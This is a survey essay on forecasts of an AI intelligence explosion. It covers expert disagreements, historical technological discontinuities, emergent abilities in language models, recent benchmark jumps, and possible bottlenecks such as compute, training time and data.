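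*Lab vs. Life* identifies where this account differs from *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that progress comes from repeated exchanges between research and real use, so slow adoption eventually holds back invention too. But an AI company adopting its own models needs no regulator's approval, has staff who understand them and can rewrite its procedures in a week. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms can therefore coexist with very rapid change inside the companies that matter most to the feedback loop. Yudkowsky forecasts both, since he expects regulation and habit to keep the economy on trend until the end.

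One reader objected to Dwarkesh Patel that they used AI every day at work and saw no sign of the revolution he described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely accepted the observation. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, and he thought it naive to look at GPT-6 and expect it to automate all office work. His forecast of superintelligence by 2030 depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs.

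Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the dispute in a joint article with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI existed, and that a strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They still disagree mostly about whether such a system is coming soon. A reader could accept nearly everything in Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay about how technologies spread and still side with either group on that question.

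### More than research labour

Erdil thinks AI needs more than research labour. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, they thought AGI was about three decades away. The two had worked together at Epoch AI and just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did become much more powerful, but growth also needed better farming, transport, finance and law, which more horsepower alone would not have supplied. Similarly, Erdil expected full automation to need far more computing power, new kinds of data and many inventions outside AI.

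According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Besiroglu thought an intelligence explosion implausible but expected economic output eventually to double every year or two. These beliefs are compatible because growth could become extremely fast even if each generation of AI were only slightly better than the last. Today a rich economy can quickly build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, investment would add workers as well as machines, and the larger economy could then invest in still more of both.

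The best answer to Erdil is that the loop can start once AI research is automated, even if the rest of the economy isn't, and the new systems could then help to remove the other obstacles. Erdil's list of missing inputs counts against this only if AI research also requires some of them. The most obvious candidate is computing power for experiments.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, have argued about this for years. In a conversation for Epoch AI, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion in which he expected the wait for AGI to be about three times as long as Ajeya Cotra did, and she expected it to be about three times as long as Kokotajlo did. Erdil and Kokotajlo met again on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on more than he had expected.

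Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel gives Erdil's estimate as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as over 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years. Both considered the difference fairly small.

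Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much progress AI could make with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects that weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, will then "melt away" as research speeds up. Erdil accepts that better AI would use the same resources more efficiently, but he doubts whether this could continue through enough orders of magnitude to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence.

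The next few years may not settle the disagreement, because a reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives the explosion a 20% chance of happening by 2029, another gives it 50%, and an observer starts out undecided between them. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, the observer should favour the first forecaster by only about 62 to 38. If the explosion happens, the observer should favour the second by about 71 to 29.

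The gap looks much wider in dates. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The milestones differ, and full automation includes physical work that a superintelligence might take some time to organise. Still, fourteen years is many times longer than one, so the ratio between their waiting times is about the same as in 2023. But Erdil now gives serious weight to a scenario he used to consider implausible. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

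Erdil and Kokotajlo agree more about what to do than about timelines. Both think society needs a workable plan for a possible transformation, and that the West should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies developing it slow down substantially. This difference comes partly from their different probabilities and partly from a separate disagreement about how well future AIs would treat people.

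Patel has moved further than Erdil, writing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. Some of this convergence may have social causes. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture around the leading laboratories amplifies every worry about AI, and notes that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when expected. Lambert also accepts that those laboratories now have thousands of AI agents doing fairly productive work, so their staff are reacting to something real.

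In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to describe what a sceptic can still reasonably believe. He divides the view he doubts into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. A "responsible" sceptic rejects these claims without denying what current systems can do or assuming that no machine could match human abilities. Like Thorstad, Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

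Williams largely shares this scepticism but thinks it has two limits. First, none of its arguments is conclusive, so sceptics must allow that the other side may be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously. Second, the arguments concern only speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect, but the strongest of them give no reason to doubt the direction of change. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, goes further and doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on one at all.

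Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2070 agree about where AI is heading, but only the second can count on new laws, a generation of trained safety researchers and decades of experience with weaker systems.

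## Have technologies and AI models jumped before?

The dispute about sudden jumps is partly about how inventions usually develop, and history can help answer that. Over several years, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last major update in 2020) collected cases in which a technology might have jumped ahead of its trend.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for them, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports a total of around ninety suggestions. For each one they investigated, the researchers looked for records of something people cared about, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They avoided measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Katja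 Grace's street. They couldn't find data for many suggestions and never got to others, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including building height and the strength of chess programs.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress and subtracted the years that had actually passed. In its example, a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a long stall followed by catching up doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts also left out the first step from nothing, since every new product goes from zero to one.

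The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of more than ten years, but many of the records were too patchy to show a clear trend beforehand. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. Only ten events passed this test with a jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. Here are six of them:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
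| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
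| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a form of energy that physicists had only recently discovered and needed a critical mass of material to work. The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Yudkowsky's example of the first reactor comes from the same project, so it belongs to one of the most extreme cases in the paper. Whether there was a jump depends on the measure, because AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak.

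The transatlantic flight, by contrast, involved no sudden improvement in aircraft. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early aircraft flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. By the time one could fly that far, in 1919, aircraft were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Sixteen years of gradual improvement therefore appeared in the Atlantic speed record all at once. Grace thinks somebody watching rockets improve could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

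### How often to expect a jump

On average, each trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, a single measure of AI would have about a 1% chance of such a jump per decade.

This rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. Twelve of the 38 had at least one large, clear jump, and a random sample would presumably have fewer, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Some errors lower the rate instead. The researchers followed some trends only briefly, and their strict test may have excluded real jumps where the data were poor. Grace came to think jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't looking for them.

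The estimated chance of a large jump also depends on whether we count by data point or by calendar year. About 1.4% of the new data points in these trends were large, clear jumps. If companies release 20 important AI models a year and each counts as a data point, the chance of a large jump would be about 25% a year, compared with 0.1% by calendar year. The 25% figure is surely wrong, since data points in the older trends were often decades apart. But 0.1% may be too low for a field that changes as much in a year as others did in a decade. The 0.1% figure also applies to only one measure at a time. With fifty unrelated measures of AI, each with a 0.1% chance per year, the chance that at least one would jump within a decade is about 39%.

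A ten-year threshold suits slow technologies better than AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A one-year jump would be too small for AI Impacts to count, but it would multiply the horizon by eight, taking an AI from tasks that last a working week to tasks that last nearly two months. The rarity of ten-year jumps should therefore do little to reassure anyone worried about a jump of one or two years.

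Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve it was expected to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of steady exponential growth. But British warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. If AI research is speeding itself up, a new model could similarly look like a jump from a straight line but fit an accelerating curve. Ships soon stopped following their accelerating curve, however, and on many measures nobody built a larger one than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

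Trends in individual product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. This suggests jumps are less likely in something like general AI capability, which companies work hard to improve, though Grace left open whether effort makes progress smoother. Neither of the study's two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years. Chess programs improved so steadily that one four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, was a few years ahead, but the earlier trend covered only two years.

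Jumps also tended to begin periods of faster progress. In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace warns that this was a quick observation. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

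### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Language models seemed to provide more direct evidence of jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion adjustable values scored close to zero, and scores rose steeply from that size up. On a broad exam of school and professional subjects, models with up to about 10 billion adjustable values did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did far better.

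*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to the scoring rule. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing rules. One rule gives credit only when the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only when the model rates the correct option as the most likely. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores rose steadily with model size. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a harsh enough rule.

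Suppose a task has 30 steps, an error in any of them ruins the result, and the errors are independent. The chance of full success is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 30:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 98% | 29.4 | 55% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

Between 90% and 98%, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a tenth, but the rate of full success rises from 4% to 55%. A researcher who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

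A sudden rise in a test score is therefore poor evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model. This weakens the support that emergent abilities seemed to give Yudkowsky and Soares, who think AI may be approaching an unknown threshold. But the rise from 4% to 55% is still real, and gradual improvement can have a sudden practical effect. A company that needs all 30 steps done correctly has no use for 27 of them, so it might ignore the first AI and buy the second.

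The faster errors disappear, the more abrupt the jump. Raising accuracy from 90% to 98% means cutting the error rate to a fifth, which takes about 28 months if the rate halves every year and about nine if it halves every four months. People could use partial scores to see a jump coming, but only if they know which steps matter and whether the AI can recover from a mistake. An AI that notices and corrects its errors will do better than the table shows. Schaeffer and his colleagues found their smoother measures after the jumps had appeared, which is much easier than choosing the right measure beforehand.

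Some abrupt changes during training don't come from the scoring rule. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found that language models suddenly get better at using earlier parts of a text at a certain point early in training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). At the same time, the models develop components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. The change appears as a bump even in the model's overall prediction error, which normally falls smoothly.

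Other transitions look abrupt but develop gradually. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic. It first memorised its training examples, and only much later, quite suddenly, began to get new ones right. By examining its internal calculations, they found that the network had been building a general method for some time before its test results improved. The results improved sharply as the network lost what it had memorised.

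In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that their language models did no better than guessing on several exams until the models' overall prediction error fell below a certain level. Scores then began to improve. This happened even with scoring rules that gave partial credit, so Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover every case.

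These real transitions are small compared with everything a model can do. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model learns a huge number of separate skills, each abruptly but at a different time, so its overall performance improves smoothly. In that case, a large jump would require many skills to arrive together, or one skill that many others depend on, as in the argument from a missing piece.

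### ARC-AGI-3

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When ARC Prize, which runs the test, launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. With adapted software it scored 100%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

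The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) refers to this adapted software, which preserves a model's reasoning and not just the notes it saves. With Astra set to medium effort, switching to this software raised the score from 38.6% to 98.4%. The software explains that gap, but Astra still scored more than 60 points above the March models without it. The gap is a small, real example of the missing-piece argument, since the model could already solve nearly all the puzzles and mainly needed a better way to keep track of its reasoning.

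The ARC-AGI-3 score certainly leapt, but the test is too new for AI Impacts' method, which requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend. Faisal reports that the winning score in the yearly contest on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% to 91% in one year. At that pace, a rise of 62 points would take roughly eleven months. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose that much in six, which is only five months early. ARC Prize also designs each version around what current AIs can't do, so scores start near zero and can rise steeply once models acquire the necessary skills. METR's time horizon, a broader measure, has been rising fast but shows no sign of a comparable break.

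### Solved problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. During the recent wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. At the average rate of those 34 years, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, so by AI Impacts' measure this is a jump of more than 33 years. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that by August many mathematicians were calling the change in AI's ability a "phase transition".

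The number of famous problems solved by AI models jumped, but the ability behind it probably grew more steadily. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked the models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In the summer of 2025, models matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That progress brought them closer to research mathematics, but it wouldn't have shown up in a count of famous problems solved, just as better aircraft didn't change the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly that far.

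The number of attempts also rose. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day in October. Its model had been given about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9% and completely solved about 6%. The average result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. No mathematician could attempt 4,000 open problems, but a company with enough computers can. Even a model with a tenth of the success rate would have solved more than twenty. The size of the burst therefore depends on how many problems the company tries and when it publishes, as well as on how good the model is.

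Leech and colleagues put counterexamples at 21% of the results, and most of the others were general proofs, so the model did not succeed only by finding easy exceptions to general claims. But the count of famous problems solved will soon stop being a useful measure. At 32 every six months, AI would solve the other 68 on djbinder's list in about a year, and the count would then stop rising even if AI continued to improve.

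### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. This time the apparent jump was in an index of many benchmarks rather than a single result. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos made about six months of progress in those two months on Anthropic's own index. But outside estimates placed it roughly on trend on a similar index from Epoch AI.

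Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agent tasks. A reader replied that the outsiders had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the two results rest on the same data, and the choice of models for comparison may explain much of the difference. Mythos was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, but those had been behind the best in the industry, so its improvement on the industry's previous best could have been ordinary in size.

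Todd considers four explanations. The result might be a fluke or a case of catching up; Anthropic might have used unusually large amounts of compute; the model might have learned general skills that make much longer tasks possible; or AI might have sped up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible, and thinks AI wasn't yet helping researchers enough to account for the gain. Anthropic also credited the improvements it could identify to its human researchers, though it didn't publish the details.

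Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times larger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that its training took about 10²⁷ operations, close to what Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute would predict. If he is right, Mythos was a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry, though nobody outside the company knows the real figure.

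Even on Anthropic's index, Mythos was only about four months ahead of schedule, which is tiny by AI Impacts' standard. But Todd estimates from that index that Mythos had a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and two months of progress, with a doubling time of four months, would have raised that to only 17 hours. A small jump in a fast-moving field can therefore more than double the length of task an AI can do.

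Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the company's earlier trend. Mythos's jump above that trend therefore doesn't look like the start of a lasting acceleration, though Opus 4.7 probably came too soon to benefit much from Mythos's help. If extra compute explains the jump, Anthropic made progress sooner than it otherwise would have, and another such jump would require another large increase in compute.

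## What could slow or stop AI-driven AI progress?

If Mythos's jump came from extra compute, Anthropic relied on a resource that a software-only feedback loop wouldn't have. The estimates of r don't settle whether such a loop would keep accelerating. AI research also needs experiments, time, data and some work that AI still can't do.

A shortage of any of these might prevent an explosion by keeping progress from ever accelerating by itself. Progress might instead speed up to some multiple of today's pace and then stop accelerating. Or an explosion might only be delayed until somebody removes the shortage.

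### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute for these experiments one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for thinking and programming and five for running experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming instantly, the project still takes five days because of the experiments. When half the work can't be sped up, a project can go at most twice as fast.

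This example assumes that better thinking can't reduce the number of experiments, but a good researcher might choose experiments so carefully that one day of computing is enough. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, meaning that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs.

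The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. Here it is for a company where labour and compute start out equally important:

| σ | Largest possible increase in research effort from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The ten-day project corresponds to a σ of 0.5. At 0.9, labour and compute are still complements, but research effort could grow several hundredfold before limited compute stopped its growth. Any ceiling on research effort still ends the acceleration eventually, because effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, since human researchers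 could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their resources between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and for each 1% fall in its relative price, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

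They then counted experiments instead of compute. A company may need an experiment nearly as large as its best model to learn something useful about that model. The best models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

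The two versions differ because they make different assumptions about whether experiments must grow with frontier models. If only full-size experiments are informative, a company whose computers can train one full-size model every three months can run four useful experiments a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. If experiments a thousandth of that size work just as well, it can run 4,000, and cleverer researchers might find ways to shrink them further. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far this will work as the largest models keep growing.

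The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This means the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The assumed ratio could be wrong by the same factor every year without affecting the estimates, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could distort both. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements.

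Another reason for caution is that many past improvements in AI software helped mainly in very large training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found such improvements because they were adding compute and looking for ways to use it. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might instead look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories do.

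A shortage of compute is therefore the most plausible obstacle to a software-only explosion, though the evidence that it would prevent one is weak. Even if it did, AI could still speed up research until it reached the limit set by compute, and more chips would raise that limit.

### The time each round takes

Even with plenty of compute, each round of improvement takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can take three months or more.

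The economic models behind r leave this out. They treat progress as a smooth curve in which every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. When r is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability rises to infinity by a fixed date. Ord replaces the curve with a staircase, where each round of the loop is one step, and proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only under two conditions:

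- The lengths of all the rounds, added up forever, must come to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds, added up forever, must come to infinity.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If every round takes three months, a company completes 16 rounds in four years, and 16 finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large they are. In Solomonoff's example, each round takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would be finished by the end of year four. Capability would then become infinite even if each round added only one point.

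The rounds also have to get shorter fast enough. If they took a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on, the first thousand would take about seven and a half years, but the rounds would never all be finished.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of real rounds could shrink towards zero, which makes a true asymptote unlikely too. But growth without an asymptote can still be faster than any exponential. An AI whose capability started at 2 and squared every three months would reach 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion within 15 months. In the last round, capability would double about every six days on average, although the round itself would still take three months. Nobody expects AI to improve by squaring, but the example shows why a shrinking doubling time is no sign that an asymptote is coming.

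Ord finds a milder path more plausible. In it, rounds get shorter as AI takes over more of the research, until they reach some minimum length, while each round keeps multiplying capability by about the same amount. If each round brings a 50% improvement and the rounds shrink from a year to a month, growth rises from 50% a year to about 130-fold a year. It then continues at that rate until AI approaches some other limit. The minimum round length therefore caps the growth rate, but the cap could be high enough for years of progress to happen in months.

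The theorem is certain, but nobody knows how short the rounds could become. A company could avoid some retraining by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. More efficient methods would also let it reach a given ability with a shorter training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that training time will slow progress, but that these workarounds might still allow an explosion.

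### Research that has to happen in order

Some research can't be divided among more workers. If a project needs ten experiments that each take a week, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before, the project will take at least ten weeks with either one researcher or a million.

The exponent λ in Jones's model allows for some of this, but it applies the same penalty however large the workforce becomes. With a λ of 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand makes progress 63 times as fast, whatever the starting number. A constant penalty may be reasonable for a company that doubles or triples its staff in a year, but it is much more doubtful for one that goes from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions.

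Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions predicting an explosion from past growth rates, the method Ho and Whitfill used to estimate r. The data come from years when the workforce grew gradually and researchers had time to learn from each result before planning the next experiment. But an automated workforce might grow a hundredfold before one important training run had finished.

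AIs that think faster can shorten the gaps between experiments, but shortening the experiments themselves requires more compute or better methods. Limits on parallel work are therefore more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one. The delay could be long if the most valuable discoveries depend on long chains of earlier results, and nobody has measured how long those chains are in AI research.

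### Work that AI can't do yet

Most calculations of an intelligence explosion start from when AI does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could accelerate while people still do some of the research.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that in the standard model, enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

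An explosion requires AI's capability and efficiency to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI can finish its own tasks with very little computing power, but research is still held up until people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computers over more tasks, so total research labour hardly grows.

How much the remaining human tasks slow AI progress depends on whether research can work around them. For instance, a team that can't tell in advance which of its ideas are good might test all of them. When people do 10% of the tasks, the maximum speedup is tenfold if every task is indispensable, but about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central estimate of how far tasks can replace each other. Getting close to 370-fold would require an enormous amount of compute.

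Tadepalli estimated both kinds of progress from recent data, scaling each so that an explosion requires a value above 1. The estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. These figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Capability exceeded 1 in 85% of the runs, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

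The capability estimate probably overstates how quickly AI will automate AI research. It assumes that AI masters tasks in order of length, and that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. On those assumptions, if people did half of all AI research today, they would do about 4% of it after another year of the recent trend. But some of that work may require judgment, which METR found AI still lacked in November, and a longer time horizon won't necessarily automate it.

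The efficiency estimate may also be too high. Tadepalli compares efficiency only with growth in research staff, leaving out compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI count both, and using them would lower Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.8.

Partial automation could also produce bursts of progress that fade. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a part of the process that AI can improve and half from a part it can't. Even if AI makes the first part free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that software using 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. They also report a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

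Tasks that are hard to automate would limit how much AI could speed up AI research until AI could do them. They would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI took them over too slowly. The best evidence on how quickly this might happen comes from METR's software tasks, which may not represent AI research very well.

### Data

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the internet will not have enough new text to support even the present rate of progress. Demonstrations by human experts may also stop helping once AI is better than they are.

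Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, because models learn from their own attempts. It suits mathematics, programming and much of AI research, where an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result. In biology, by contrast, testing an idea may require an experiment that takes weeks and gives noisy results.

For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI research could therefore accelerate even if a lack of data to learn from kept progress in medicine or management slow. This shortage would limit what the explosion achieved outside computing, and might postpone AGI, but it would not stop the loop.

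The separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven brought up compute as a possible limit, and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

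Two of the fifteen thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to recognise the good ones. A doctoral student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. Human experts with decades of experience also find it hard to pick out the valuable ones.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the latest systems, but they also worked for businesses that benefit from optimism. Some academics said their colleagues would think less of them for taking an intelligence explosion seriously.

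The counts show which limits the interviewees thought of, rather than how serious those limits are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and did not choose them at random. The interviews also took place before the 2026 models came out. Still, the concern about judging ideas matches the weakness METR found more than a year later.

### Loops that run through chips and money

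The limits on a software loop look less permanent once AI can also improve chips and earn money to pay for them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that help one another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

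Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other kinds of research. Simulated output rises to infinity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result, as long as AI takes them over fast enough.

That last condition matters a lot because the speed of automation is one of the main things in dispute. Ord's theorem also implies that the simulated growth could not reach infinity unless the time each round of the loop takes shrank towards zero, and rounds that involve building chip factories are among the slowest. The simulation is better evidence that several weak loops can add up to a strong one than that any particular event will happen within six years.

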